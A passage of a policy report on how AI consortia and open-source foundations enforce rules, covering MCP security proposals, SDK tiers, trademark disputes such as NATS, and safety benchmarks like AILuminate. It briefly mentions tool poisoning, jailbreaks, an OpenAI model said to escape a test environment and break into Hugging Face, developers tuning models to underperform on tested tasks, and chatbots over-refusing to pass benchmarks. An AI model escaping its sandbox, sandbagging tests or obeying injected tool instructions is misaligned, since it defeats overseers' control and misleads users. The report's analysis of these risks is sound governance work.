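The maintainers are still tightening those rules, sometimes in stages. In a "mix-up attack", a malicious login service tricks a client into sending it a code that an honest service issued. The defence is for each login service to label its responses with its identity. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) says that login services SHOULD add the label and that clients MUST check it if it is there. A client therefore gets no protection when an honest service omits the label. The maintainers expect a future version to make clients reject unlabelled responses. Requiring the label immediately would have cut clients off from every login service that had not yet updated, so starting with SHOULD seems sensible, provided the maintainers do make it a requirement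 later.

### Advice from outside the project

The Coalition for Secure AI is an industry group that works under OASIS, a standards organisation. Its governing board approved the group's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) on 8 January 2026, although the paper is still marked "Draft". The paper sorts 34 threats into twelve categories. Seven of the threats are specific to MCP, such as "tool poisoning", in which an attacker hides instructions to the agent in a tool's description. Nineteen are conventional security problems, and the other eight are familiar threats that take a different form in MCP.

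The paper gives developers a reason to take the threats seriously. In May 2025, a flaw in the work-management company Asana's MCP deployment let data cross between customer organisations, affecting up to 1,000 of them. The coalition also warns of consent fatigue, in which people approve prompts by reflex. This is a problem for SEP-1024 and the file-deletion rule, because each new dialog makes users a little less likely to read the next.

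The coalition worked on the paper with Anthropic and the MCP maintainers. The paper recommends changes to the protocol, but the coalition cannot make them. To change the protocol, someone has to turn a recommendation into a SEP and take it through a working group and the core maintainers. A company could also make the advice binding on its suppliers by writing it into their contracts, which might be faster.

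Outside advice can also go out of date quickly. The coalition's paper describes MCP connections as continuous sessions, which the July version removed. Syed's draft says that servers MUST NOT handle tool calls before an opening exchange of messages is complete. The July version removed that exchange too, so a server built strictly to the draft would wait for messages that are no longer sent. The maintainers had frozen the July text in May, before Syed's draft appeared.

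### What the AI Alliance requires of every project

The AI Alliance has almost the opposite problem from SEP-1024. It can withdraw its support from a project that breaks its requirements, but very little in those requirements is about safety.

| Every project must have | Can an outsider check it? | Bearing on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Named project leaders | Yes | Indirect: there is someone to contact about a problem |
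| An open account of how it makes decisions and accepts contributions | Mostly | Indirect: critics can see who decided what |
| Disclosed origins of code, data and funding | Partly, since an omission is hard to spot | Indirect: helps to trace tampered or harmful data |
| A clear way for people to contribute | Yes | Little |
| A certificate in which contributors confirm their right to share their work | Yes | Little |
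| A permissive licence and openly available results | Yes | Some outside models may use licences with safe-use terms |
| Leaders' commitment to the code of conduct and the competition rules | The commitment, yes; their conduct, case by case | Direct, but general |

Of the listed requirements, only the code of conduct mentions safety directly, and none obliges a project to undergo a safety test. The AI Alliance does list red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, among the kinds of support it can offer members' projects.

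The alliance's projects include datasets and policy papers as well as models, so no single safety test would suit them all. Openness also has some safety value because outsiders can examine a model whose data and developers they know, but this helps only if someone chooses to do it. The alliance could add a safety requirement for models alone, just as it already has separate licensing provisions for them.

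The Partnership on AI, whose guidance the alliance relied on in 2023, went into much more detail on models. In October 2023 it published guidance on deploying foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers use to build other products. The recommended practices vary with the model's capabilities and how the developer plans to release it. A well-intentioned developer could learn a lot more from this than from a general promise to be responsible. But the guidance was voluntary, and it set no penalty for developers who ignored it.

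Companies can agree on ambitious advisory guidelines more easily than on equally ambitious binding ones, because the companies' lawyers don't have to consider the consequences of failing to follow them. Advisory guidelines can also address questions of judgement, such as whether a model is too dangerous to release openly.

### Rewriting "release models responsibly"

Most AI companies would happily sign a rule that said "release models responsibly". To make it enforceable, a consortium such as the AI Alliance could replace it with two clauses:

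1. At least 14 days before publishing a model's weights, the project leader MUST post the full results of a safety evaluation of that version in the project's repository. An organisation that employs none of the project's maintainers MUST have carried out the evaluation.
2. The project leader MUST NOT publish the weights of a version that completes more than 20 per cent of the tasks in the consortium's published test of cyberattack skills.

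The number of days and the percentage are invented, but the clauses would work with other values. Both name the project leader as the person responsible. An outsider needs only two dates, a version number and a list of employers to check the evaluation clause. Anyone with enough computing power can check the cyberattack clause by downloading the weights and repeating the test. A closed model would be harder to check, because outsiders would need the developer's cooperation. The consortium could then require projects to comply with both clauses in order to use its name and hosting. It would have to check compliance before publication, because withdrawing support later would not retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

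The requirement leaves out much of what the guideline covered. A model might pass the cyberattack test and still give dangerous advice on making weapons, or be easy to retrain for fraud. A developer who knows about such a danger and publishes the model anyway has complied with both clauses but has not released it responsibly. Releasing a model responsibly also includes answering reports of harm and warning users about new problems afterwards, which neither clause mentions.

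The threshold creates problems of its own. A model that scores 19 per cent is hardly safer than one that scores 21, and a developer whose model is just over the threshold may train it to fail the tested tasks without making it much less dangerous. The companies that vote on the threshold will also know roughly how their own models score.

More clauses would cover more of these cases, but would also require more testing and lead to more argument. A consortium could also keep the original sentence as a guideline alongside the two clauses. It could not expel anyone for violating the guideline, but other members could cite it when they ask a developer why it released a model that passed every test but had a known danger.

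## Admitting, supporting and removing projects

A consortium could make clauses like these a condition of hosting, because it chooses which projects to host. It has the most leverage before it accepts a project, while the maintainers still want to be admitted. After that it can only withdraw what it provides, and how much this hurts the project depends on who owns the project's name and who pays its developers.

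### How the AAIF admits a project

Suppose the maintainers of the file-deleting agent apply to join the AAIF. Under the procedure in AAIF's *Agentic AI Foundation Project Proposals*, they fill in an application form on GitHub and prepare a presentation with help from the foundation's staff. The application then goes to the technical committee and, if the committee approves it, to the governing board. The maintainers' employer doesn't have to be a member of the foundation and doesn't become one if the project is accepted.

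Approval takes an absolute majority of all eight committee members, so a project needs five yes votes, and an abstention or absence has the same effect as a no. Four platinum companies can therefore keep out a competitor's project by not voting. The committee gives its reasons for a refusal in comments on the application, and the maintainers can reapply after three months if they have made tangible progress.

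The criteria cover security only in general terms. The Agentic AI Foundation says in its guide for applicants that it looks for projects that are ready to operate in the open "with clear governance and security practices", but it sets no minimum. A project might qualify with anything from an email address for vulnerability reports to a paid independent audit every year.

Security is even less prominent in the rules the foundation adopted in summer 2026. Manik Surtani, the foundation's chief technology officer, explains the change in *Catch Them Early* (Surtani, 2026). The AAIF originally had two phases for active projects, Growth and Impact, and both required wide-scale production use. Surtani kept meeting maintainers of useful new projects that did not qualify, so the board and the committee added a lower phase called Sandbox. The committee now judges projects in all three phases on adoption,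 community and commitment to the foundation.

To enter Sandbox, a project needs a named, active maintainer and a working implementation, plus either some early outside interest or a credible case that the project needs to exist. To move to Growth, it needs production use by two unaffiliated organisations, code from at least two organisations over six months, and a written growth plan that a committee member accepts. The committee checks on Sandbox projects after six months. If a project has not applied for Growth within twelve months, the committee opens a discussion about archiving it, which would mean it is no longer an active project at the foundation.

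A project's progress therefore depends mostly on its popularity and on shared control. The file-deleting agent could reach Growth if two companies ran it and two contributed code, while a much more careful project with one user might be archived. Sandbox projects also get no funding, marketing or "scanning", which presumably means automated checks of their code for vulnerabilities. Many of them will have only one maintainer to look for flaws.

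Surtani argues that neutral governance is easy to set up early and hard to add later. The same is true of safety practices. Developers can add an approval prompt to a project with three users in an afternoon, but with thirty thousand users they have to consider whose automated workflows the prompt will stop.

LF AI & Data, which also belongs to the Linux Foundation, has a more concrete criterion. Projects at its incubation level must hold a silver "best practices" badge, which requires them to meet a published list of development and security practices. The AAIF could adopt something similar for Growth. Committee members can already ask about security during a review and vote no if they dislike the answers, but with a written criterion, maintainers would know what to prepare. Committee members would also find it harder to approve a project from one of their own companies without proper scrutiny.

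In August 2026 the foundation admitted Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents use to find each other and delegate tasks. Google created A2A and has a seat on the technical committee. The announcement, AAIF (2026), is mostly about adoption and reports more than 150 supporting organisations and production use by banks, supply-chain companies and phone makers. Its main security detail is that agents can sign the "cards" describing what they do, so that other agents can verify their identity. Announcements are publicity, so the committee may have examined the protocol's security more closely than this one suggests.

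Admission can also promote safety by making a good tool better known. The AAIF, for example, hosts OpenSandbox, a sandbox platform for AI applications. If OpenSandbox is well maintained, developers can follow MCP's advice on sandboxes more easily.

### Managed, supported and member projects

The AI Alliance sorts projects into three classes, and its hold on a project depends on the class.

| Class | Who runs it | Who checks compliance | What the alliance can withdraw |
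|---|---|---|---|
| Managed | The alliance's own legal entity | The alliance, usually through the project's leadership team | The GitHub account, the budget and the name |
| Supported | A member organisation | The member, with review by the alliance | Help such as red-teaming, developer guidance and marketing |
| Member | A member organisation | The rules name nobody | Little beyond recognition |

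Member projects only need to release their results under open, permissive licenses and clearly invite others to take part. The member and the alliance's operations committee decide together when such a project joins or leaves, without involving the boards.

The people who run managed and supported projects are usually the first to check them. This works well enough for requirements that outsiders can verify, such as the licence, but it would work badly for a safety test, because people with a release date to meet would be testing their own model.

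If the AI Alliance stopped supporting a project over a breach, a company the size of IBM would lose little. IBM has its own marketing staff and security testers, and under the alliance's rules it would already control the code and the issue list. A university group with two programmers could lose much more, particularly if it relied on the alliance for red-teaming. But withdrawing red-teamers is an odd response to a safety breach, because it reduces testing just after the breach has shown that the project needs it.

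The alliance's other option is to "rally the community and its resources". A board or its delegate must approve this each time, and the alliance has not specified what this option covers. It is practical for some breaches. For example, if a project has failed to disclose where its data came from, volunteers could trace the sources and write the missing documentation.

A company that refuses to change a dangerous default is a harder case. The licence lets volunteers publish a corrected fork, but the original would presumably keep its name, its website and most of its users. Correcting a large model might also take computing power that volunteers don't have. If the project belonged to IBM, the remedy might need approval from the charity's board, which an IBM employee chairs. A large company would probably take public criticism from other members more seriously than anything else in this clause,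 but members could criticise it without the clause.

### The NATS dispute

A dispute over NATS, a project outside AI, shows more clearly what a foundation can keep. NATS is software that passes messages between programs, and its users include Walmart and Volvo. Derek Collison created it, and his company, Synadia, donated it in 2018 to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts Kubernetes. Synadia tried to take it back in 2025.

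The dispute grew out of an unfinished trademark transfer. CNCF's charter requires every project's trademarks to be transferred to the Linux Foundation. According to CNCF's *Protecting NATS and the integrity of open source* (2025), Collison promised in writing to transfer the name and logo, but Major League Baseball objected to the name because "Nats" is also short for the Washington Nationals. CNCF paid lawyers to help, and rejected settlement terms that might have limited the community's use of the name. It then gave Synadia the choice of keeping "NATS" as a commercial brand and renaming the open project, or settling with the league and handing over the trademarks. Synadia chose to settle and later accepted $10,000 from CNCF towards its legal costs, but never completed the transfer.

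CNCF failed to act on this for about five years. Its technology chief, Chris Aniszczyk, told Runtime in *Synadia backs down from CNCF trademark dispute* that CNCF had more than 200 projects and assumed that members would eventually follow the rules they had signed. Collison told Runtime he had thought the transfer was due only once NATS "graduated", meaning it had reached CNCF's highest maturity level. NATS was still one level below.

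On 27 March 2025 Synadia's lawyers demanded control of the nats.io web domain and the project's GitHub repository, and gave CNCF two weeks to comply. They argued that the promise to hand over the trademarks was "too vague to be enforceable", as The Stack's *We want it back* reports. Maintainers linked to Synadia had also voted privately to leave CNCF. Synadia planned to publish the server, the central part of NATS, under the Business Source License, which keeps the code visible but restricts commercial use until an open licence replaces it some years later.

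CNCF refused, and in late April it made the dispute public. It called for new maintainers and began a review of the project's health. According to heise online's *Is a split imminent?*, the Linux Foundation had decided on 23 April to ask the US Patent and Trademark Office to cancel Synadia's registrations.

Collison (2025), in *Looking Ahead with Clarity and Purpose for NATS.io*, replied that Synadia and its predecessor had funded about 97 per cent of contributions to the server. CNCF countered that more than 700 other organisations had contributed to NATS. Both figures could be right, because Collison counted only the server and the other organisations may each have contributed very little. By his count, the top contributor from outside the two companies ranked 22nd.

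Collison also wrote that Synadia had never considered relicensing all of the code, but the exit proposal, as CNCF quotes it, did commit Synadia to the restrictive licence for the server. He promised that one version of the server and all the client software would stay open. He presented the exit as a way to avoid "forced archival", since a project so dependent on one company does not fit CNCF's model. The AAIF's new Growth rule, which requires two contributing organisations, could put some AAIF projects in the same position.

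Synadia backed down within a week of CNCF's announcement. Collison told Runtime that the damage and ugliness were "not worth it for anyone". Under the settlement of 1 May (CNCF, 2025), Synadia agreed to assign both trademark registrations to the Linux Foundation, and CNCF kept the domain and the repositories. Synadia stayed on as a maintainer and can still turn the code into a commercial product, but only under a new name.

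The legal petition probably mattered less than the reaction of customers and other developers, because the patent office could not have ruled so quickly. Collison (2025), in *Synadia and the NATS project*, described a "tremendous amount of feedback" from both groups and said that Synadia had only been considering a commercial fork. Because the dispute was settled, no court tested whether a charter clause is enough when the owner has not signed the trademarks over.

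### What a foundation keeps

CNCF could keep only the name, the domain and the repositories. Synadia paid the developers and was free to copy the code. The Stack thought it very unclear whether anyone else would have fixed bugs in NATS if Synadia had left. CNCF could have won every legal point and still ended up with a well-known name on software that nobody maintained, which would have been bad for anyone relying on that software to be secure.

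Companies that want to leave can instead fork the project. In 2022 Grafana copied the code of Cortex, a CNCF database project, and continued its own version as Mimir. Cortex stayed at CNCF with the maintainers who remained. Grafana had to establish a new name, but it did not need anyone's permission. Collison did not want to fork NATS under a new name because he had spent 15 years on the brand, so the trademark gave CNCF strong leverage over him. CNCF would have less leverage over a company that cared less about the name.

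If the Linux Foundation holds the MCP name on the terms it applies to CNCF projects, Anthropic could leave with a copy of the code and its own engineers, but it would have to rename its version. Thousands of existing servers advertise support for MCP, and their developers would have to decide which version to follow. Four of the core maintainers work for other companies, so the original project would keep more expertise than NATS would have had without Synadia.

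A foundation could also use the name against a project that it wants to remove for safety reasons. When CNCF archives a project, the Linux Foundation keeps the trademark and CNCF stops providing support. The maintainers can continue only under another name. This is a serious loss for a popular project, and the threat of it might persuade maintainers to add an approval prompt that they had been resisting. Carrying out the threat would help users much less, because copies of the agent that people had already installed would still delete files, and an archived repository is unlikely to receive a fix.

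All of this depends on the foundation owning the trademark. After the dispute, CNCF began checking whether all of its projects had completed their trademark transfers and other onboarding steps. CNCF's *Minutes of a meeting of the Governing Board* (2025) record a June estimate that this would take several months or more. Requiring a signed transfer before admitting each project would have been far easier, because the owner still had a reason to sign then.

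### When nobody owns the name

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software and approves licences that meet it, applied to trademark "open source", its most important term, but let the application lapse. In a June 1999 announcement, which appears in OSI's *Open Source Certification* (2007), its president, Eric Raymond, explained that the US trademark office would almost certainly have refused the application because the term was too descriptive. Without a trademark, OSI would have to rely on "market pressure".

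Market pressure did little to stop Meta from calling its Llama models open source. OSI asked Meta to correct the description of Llama 2 in 2023. OSI's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* says the licence breaks the open source definition because it limits commercial use for some users and because an acceptable use policy forbids certain purposes. A year later Meta was still using the term for Llama 3. OSI objected again in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* and promised to continue with public statements, events and educational work, but it had few other options. After OSI published a separate definition of open-source AI, a Meta spokesperson answered that there was "no single open source AI definition", according to OODA Loop's *Open source AI must reveal its training data per new OSI definition*.

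OSI owns trademarks on its name, its logo and the phrase "OSI Approved Open Source License". Its guidelines require anyone who misuses one of these to correct the use or stop within ten days of a written notice. One commenter on OSI's forum urged it to send trademark letters, but these trademarks would not stop Meta from calling Llama simply "open source".

A consortium that wanted to control who may call a model "safe" or "responsible" would probably face the same problem, because those words are just as descriptive. It would need its own distinctive name, most likely attached to a certificate.

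OSI's complaint also poses a problem for anyone who wants safety rules in licences. An acceptable use policy is one of the few ways a developer can forbid dangerous uses of an open-weight model, but under OSI's definition a licence that forbids any field of use is not open source. OSI argues that nobody can know beforehand which uses will be good or bad, and it notes that Meta's policy rules out work on critical infrastructure that might be very beneficial. The AI Alliance is more relaxed about safe-use terms in the licences of supported models, partly because such terms are so popular.

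### Removing members and individuals

Expelling a company is the most drastic sanction a consortium can threaten, but it is a poor way to deal with an unsafe project. CNCF accused Synadia of breaking the policies in its membership contract, yet expulsion was not among the responses it announced. The likely reason is that Synadia would have lost its membership benefits but kept the disputed trademarks, and would have had less reason to keep maintaining NATS.

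Membership and hosting are also separate at the AAIF. If the foundation expelled Anthropic, the company would lose its seats on the board and the technical committee, where the other companies can outvote it. MCP would stay at the foundation, and Anthropic's employees Soria Parra and Delimarsky would keep their vetoes and remain in charge of it.

The AI Alliance's published governance rules contain no procedure for suspending or expelling a member organisation. A board trying to remove a member would have to decide the grounds, the hearing process and the voting rules during the dispute, and the member's lawyers would question each of them. Competition law adds risk when the members who vote for an expulsion sell rival products.

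Rules for individuals are more developed. The alliance's code of conduct binds everyone who takes part, not only project leaders. The alliance's definition of a collaborator includes the actions of any AI agent that a person owns or oversees, so someone whose coding agent floods a project with bad changes or slips in a harmful one can't escape the code by blaming the agent.

Removing one person's access is quick, and users still have a maintainer unless that person was the only one. It makes sense when the person is the problem, for example because they harass others or hide a vulnerability. It is much less effective when a company has decided to ship an unsafe feature, since the company can quickly assign another engineer to the work.

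## Conformance tests, tiers and certificates

Expelling a member or archiving a project comes late, because someone must first notice the problem and a board must then vote. A conformance test can work earlier. It raises the chance that someone detects a breach (q in the earlier formula), because other people can repeat the test and compare results. If the consortium also publishes a grade and can lower it, a developer who fails the test faces a penalty, so s is no longer zero.

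The MCP project grades its official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that let programmers use the protocol without writing every message by hand. A mistake in a kit can spread to every program that uses it, so it makes sense to test the kits.

### MCP's three tiers

Harper and Weinberger (2025), in *SDKs Tiering System*, proposed the tiers because users couldn't easily tell which SDKs supported logins or how quickly the maintainers would patch a security flaw. They considered publishing only a percentage score, but that wouldn't measure the quality of support. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* gives the current rules, which combine test results with deadlines.

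| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required tests passed | 100% | 80% | No minimum |
| New protocol features | Before the new version's release | Within six months | No commitment |
| First label on a reported issue | Within two business days | Within a month | No requirement |
| Critical bugs resolved | Within 7 days | Within two weeks | No requirement |
| Stable release | Required | At least one | Not required |

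A critical bug is either a failure of a basic function or a security flaw that scores at least 7 out of 10 on CVSS, a common severity scale. The time allowed for a fix starts when a maintainer labels the bug critical, not when somebody reports it. At Tier 2, a maintainer could take a month to label a serious flaw and two more weeks to fix it without missing either deadline. At Tier 1, the same two steps can take at most about a week and a half. Flaws reported through MCP's private channel may not appear in these figures, because they have no public issue to label. Even so, the rules are stricter than the original proposal, which gave Tier 2 no deadline for critical bugs.

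In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol's *SDKs* page listed the TypeScript, Python, C# and Go kits in Tier 1, Java and Rust in Tier 2, and Swift, Ruby, PHP and Kotlin in Tier 3. The project had all four Tier 1 kits ready for developers to try before the July specification came out, in line with the deadline for new features.

### Which tests count, and who decides

The maintainers of each official kit run the test suite on their current code and publish the results. The score counts only the required tests for the version of the specification the kit targets. It leaves out tests marked as pending or skipped, tests of experimental features, and tests of compatibility with older versions that the maintainers don't claim to support.

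A test also stops affecting any kit's tier once a maintainer of the test suite labels it "disputed", until the dispute is resolved. A developer who thinks a test contradicts the specification opens an issue and cites the relevant text. If the developer and the maintainer disagree about what the specification means, either can ask the core maintainers for a ruling. The specification overrides the test, which is sensible because a faulty test would otherwise lead every kit to make the same mistake. A developer whose kit fails a security test could gain time by disputing the test, but only if a test maintainer agrees to apply the label.

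The SDK Working Group decides on promotions and relegations and records its reasons. It may relegate a Tier 1 kit if any test on the latest stable release fails continuously for four weeks, and a Tier 2 kit if more than 20 per cent of the tests fail for that long. It may also relegate a kit whose maintainers leave issues unaddressed for two months. Under the group's Model Context Protocol charter, maintainers of the official kits are members by default, so they grade each other's kits and their own. A separate conformance project writes the tests, which makes it harder for the group to protect a weak kit quietly.

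Relegation is a mild sanction. The kit keeps its code, hosting and "official" status, and loses only a badge on a web page. Losing the badge may matter a lot to a company choosing a language for a new product, but hardly at all to one that has already written its product in PHP. The group has no authority over kits from outside the project. These unofficial kits have no tier, but they can still run the suite and publish the results, as mcpkit's *Conformance Coverage* does.

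### SEP-2484 and the missing tests

A perfect score means little if the tests cover only half of the specification. When the tiers began, nothing ensured that the tests kept up with the specification, so an SDK could pass every test and still lack major features. The Model Context Protocol project has since made final SEP-2484, a testing rule from March 2026 that holds up new proposals until their tests exist.

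The proposal's reference implementation must pass the new test. A "traceability file" must list every MUST and SHOULD in the proposal, with either the check that covers it or a reason for not checking it. Failing a check on a SHOULD produces only a warning.

Suppose the file-deletion proposal reaches this stage with two clauses. The first says that a server MUST send the user a question before it deletes a file, and its row in the file would point to a test. The second says that the client MUST display the question in full, and its row would contain an exclusion because the rule exempts displays. The exclusion doesn't make users safer, but it lets readers see which clause nobody tests. SEP-2484 suggests treating a proposal with ten MUSTs and eight exclusions as a warning that either the proposal is very hard to test or the test's author stopped early.

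The proposal's sponsor checks that the file is complete and decides which sentences count as requirements. SEP-2484 considered letting the test maintainers judge whether the coverage is sufficient, but rejected this because nobody had chosen them to approve changes to the specification. That concern is fair, but the decision means that a sponsor who wants the proposal to succeed also decides how much testing is enough.

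Assessments use a fixed release of the test suite, so that adding a test doesn't immediately lower a kit's score. A new security test therefore has no effect on any tier until an assessment adopts a newer release. SEP-2484 also exempts advice on making software harder to attack, and it requires no security tests beyond those that a proposal's own requirements call for.

### The audit of the PHP kit

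The MCP project audited its PHP kit on 19 August 2026 and left it in Tier 3. The following breakdown is based on the results that the kit's maintainers report in Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*.

| Scenarios tested | Total | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 67 | 67 | 0 |
| Client: authorisation | 39 | 1 | 38 |
| Client: everything else | 11 | 9 | 2 |

The server score is perfect, but the client passed only 10 of 50 scenarios (20 per cent), and Tier 2 requires 80 per cent. The kit would have stayed in Tier 3 even with better client results, because it has never had a stable release (its latest version was 0.7.1).

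These results are encouraging for a company that wants to build an MCP server in PHP. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* page for the kit, the server side checks the access tokens it receives and enforces each token's limits. A company building a client that must log in to other people's servers has much more reason for caution. The missing features include registering with a login service and checking which login service issued a response. That check appears to be the defence against the mix-up attack.

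Many of the 38 authorisation scenarios the kit failed probably reflect features that don't exist yet rather than security holes, and a client that can't log in will often just fail to connect. The danger comes when a programmer with a deadline writes the missing login code without help. The maintainers had at least declared every authorisation failure in the kit's public test files before the audit, so a careful programmer could have found them.

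The label "Tier 3" conveys none of this. It could put off a company building a server, even though the kit passed every server test, and a company building a client couldn't tell from the label what is wrong.

Tier 2 could be misleading in the opposite direction. The client needs to pass 40 of the 50 scenarios to reach 80 per cent. If the maintainers fixed both of the other failures and 28 of the authorisation failures, it would pass exactly 40. Once the kit had a stable release and met the other criteria, it could then enter Tier 2 while still failing about a quarter of its authorisation scenarios, 10 in all. The project could avoid this by publishing a separate authorisation score beside each tier, which would take little work because the suite already produces the results.

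Even Tier 1 applies only to the kit. It means that the kit passes the required tests and that its maintainers have committed to fixing critical bugs within a week. A programmer can still use the kit to build a client that approves every action automatically, or a server whose file tool exposes the whole disk. Tier 1 also doesn't protect against tool poisoning, because a poisoned tool description can fully comply with the protocol.

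### C2PA and the Nikon Z6III

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for recording where a photo or video came from. A camera that supports it signs each image with a cryptographic key, and a digital certificate links the key to the device or software that made the signature. C2PA keeps a "trust list" of certificate authorities approved to issue these certificates. All software that checks images must recognise the authorities on the list.

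In August 2025 Nikon added the function to its Z6III camera and described it as compliant with the standard. Within about a week the photographer Adam Horshack had found a way around it. As heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains, he copied an image file from another camera onto the Z6III's memory card and used the multiple-exposure function to combine it with a black frame. The Z6III then signed the result as if it had taken the picture. Horshack later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

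Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued for the camera since the launch. Customers' genuine photos lost their credentials too. The suspension stopped new certificates, but a camera could keep signing photos if its owner had not reconnected it to Nikon's online service. According to Nikon's manual, such a camera still displays a revoked certificate as valid.

The revocation also worked only if other people's software checked for it. Tools for verifying C2PA images did not check for revoked certificates by default, so they continued to accept the fake pictures. When Horshack forced the tools to check, his images failed. He asked the developers of one open-source tool to turn the check on by default.

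An outsider found the flaw, the manufacturer revoked the certificates, and only the developers of checking tools could make the revocation fully effective. PetaPixel reports no action by C2PA. The consortium could in principle have removed a certificate authority from its list, but that would have been a crude response to a fault in one camera because it could have affected every other product that relied on the same authority. Requiring all checking tools to look for revoked certificates would probably have helped more.

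### MLCommons and its safety grades

MLCommons, a trade association with members from industry and universities, runs benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. Its best-known benchmark, MLPerf, measures how fast computers train and run AI models. Hardware companies advertise their MLPerf results, so they have reason to exaggerate their own and to check their competitors'.

The MLCommons review rules, as of 2024, use that rivalry. Companies that submit results can inspect each other's code before publication, and each must review at least one other entry. An objection has to cite the offending lines and the rule they break. If the review committee supports the objection and rejects the proposed fix, it can ask for the entry to be withdrawn or moved to the "open" division, where the rules are looser. If the submitting companies can't reach consensus, they vote, and a company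 may vote on a complaint about its own entry. The rules state that the process works through a "balance of interests rather than by avoiding conflict of interest". If the vote is tied and no neutral chair is willing to vote, a random number generator decides the outcome.

Checks continue after the review. Under MLCommons' *MLPerf Audit Guidelines*, auditors compare the real machine with its description, and the company must explain any discrepancy in writing. Any MLCommons member can object to a published result if correcting it would reduce performance by more than 5 per cent. The chairs screen the objection and, if they accept it, appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest.

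MLCommons also owns the MLPerf name, which gives it some power over companies that never submit anything. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* let a company publish a result that MLCommons has not reviewed, provided the company labels it "unverified". A company has three business days to take down material that breaks them. MLCommons can also criticise the company publicly, refuse its future entries or, after repeated violations, permanently mark its results as non-compliant.

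AILuminate applies similar sanctions to safety. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of how chatbots respond to prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm and unqualified medical advice. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the official test has 12,000 hidden prompts per language, and a group of AI models judges the answers. The grades run from Poor to Excellent. "Good" means that a chatbot gave between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unacceptable answers as a reference system, which MLCommons based on two of the safest small open models it tested. "Excellent" means that fewer than 0.1 per cent of answers were unacceptable, or fewer than 12 in 12,000.

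A developer must not study the hazard categories and tune a chatbot to refuse questions on those topics. The system it advertises must also have the same weights, instructions and safety features as the one MLCommons tested. Ghosh and colleagues list possible penalties, which include restricted use of the name, public corrections and a permanent ban. Even an accidental violation can lead to the ban. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* are stricter than the MLPerf rules and forbid companies to publish unofficial results, even with a label.

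Unlike MLPerf, AILuminate does not have competitors read each other's code. MLCommons sees only a chatbot's answers and relies on technical checks and periodic declarations from developers to detect violations. Developers who break the rules are therefore probably much less likely to be caught than in MLPerf, although the penalties are at least as severe.

Developers can also avoid a grade. MLCommons' French results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, lists systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA under "Opt Out", which means that the provider either prohibits benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. Publishing the names puts slight pressure on the companies, but a customer can't tell whether a system would have done badly. MLCommons later adopted a policy meant to include as many systems as possible, which gives developers notice and a practice test first.

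In February 2026 MLCommons (2026) announced an AILuminate Global Assurance Program, with support from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm, to connect general standards with measured performance. By June MLCommons also had a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The draft covers open-weight models without naming them. Anonymity is reasonable while the test is in development, but it also means that no developer loses anything by doing badly.

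### Certifying Kubernetes platforms for AI

Kubernetes is software that runs applications across many machines, and cloud companies sell their own versions of it. CNCF has long certified these versions so that customers can move between them. In November 2025 it added a programme for platforms that run AI. CNCF's *New initiative targets cloud native AI portability and reliability across environments* (2025) presents the programme as a way to make these platforms consistent and portable.

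The number of certified platforms rose from 18 to 31 by March 2026, according to CNCF (2026). The programme also introduced tougher requirements, mostly for performance and compatibility, such as fast communication between parts of an application. Vendors still assessed themselves at that point. CNCF planned to add automated tests and a bot to verify the results during 2026, and standards for sandboxing and data privacy later in the year.

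The rule closest to a safety requirement is that certified platforms must be able to run AI agents reliably in sandboxes. CNCF promises a space where agents work "without the chance of escaping their assigned limits". A self-assessment can't support a promise that strong. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had first escaped from a test environment.

The certificate also doesn't cover every important company. In TechTarget's *CNCF Kubernetes AI program faces scrutiny from IT analysts*, Steven Dickens of HyperFrame Research called Nvidia "the center of gravity" and asked how CNCF would bring it into the programme. Chris Aniszczyk of CNCF replied that Nvidia staff had attended the programme's meetings, but that Nvidia doesn't sell the kind of hosted Kubernetes service the programme certifies.

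### Passing the test without being safe

The main objection to all these programmes is that testing whether two programs work together is far easier than testing whether either one is safe, and that companies will then work on passing the test. The Kubernetes certificate fits the first part of this objection well, as does the Nikon case, in which the camera produced a valid signature on a false picture.

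But some rules serve both purposes. An MCP server that passes a test by rejecting another service's token has done almost exactly what the security rule requires, so even a developer who cares only about the score fixes the vulnerability. Working towards the test is a problem mainly when the test covers a small sample of the possible situations. Nobody can try every harmful request on a chatbot, so a developer can improve its answers to the kinds of prompt in the test and leave the rest unchanged.

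Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models received "Good" or "Very Good" grades on AILuminate, but that every model tested became less safe when researchers used jailbreaks. MLCommons acknowledges that a chatbot could do well on AILuminate by refusing to say anything useful, though it considers this unlikely in practice. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from the commercial testing firm Artificial Analysis, introduces a safety index that addresses this problem by scoring models on answering harmless requests as well as on refusing harmful ones. AILuminate could do the same.

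MLCommons also argues that developers have "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat. This is hard to accept because MLCommons wants customers to use the grades when they choose products, and a grade that influences sales gives developers a reason to cheat. If the grades didn't influence sales, they would be a weak sanction.

A better reply is that the tester can hide the questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google let outside evaluators test one of its Gemini models in August 2026 without Google seeing the prompts or the evaluators getting the model's weights. After both sides had approved the code that would run in a sealed computing environment, the evaluators' encrypted prompts and the model went into it. One of the evaluators, the non-profit AVERI, used AILuminate prompts that MLCommons had held back, according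 to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The US standards agency NIST has also started testing models on hidden data, but the first tasks cover image analysis, not safety, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026).

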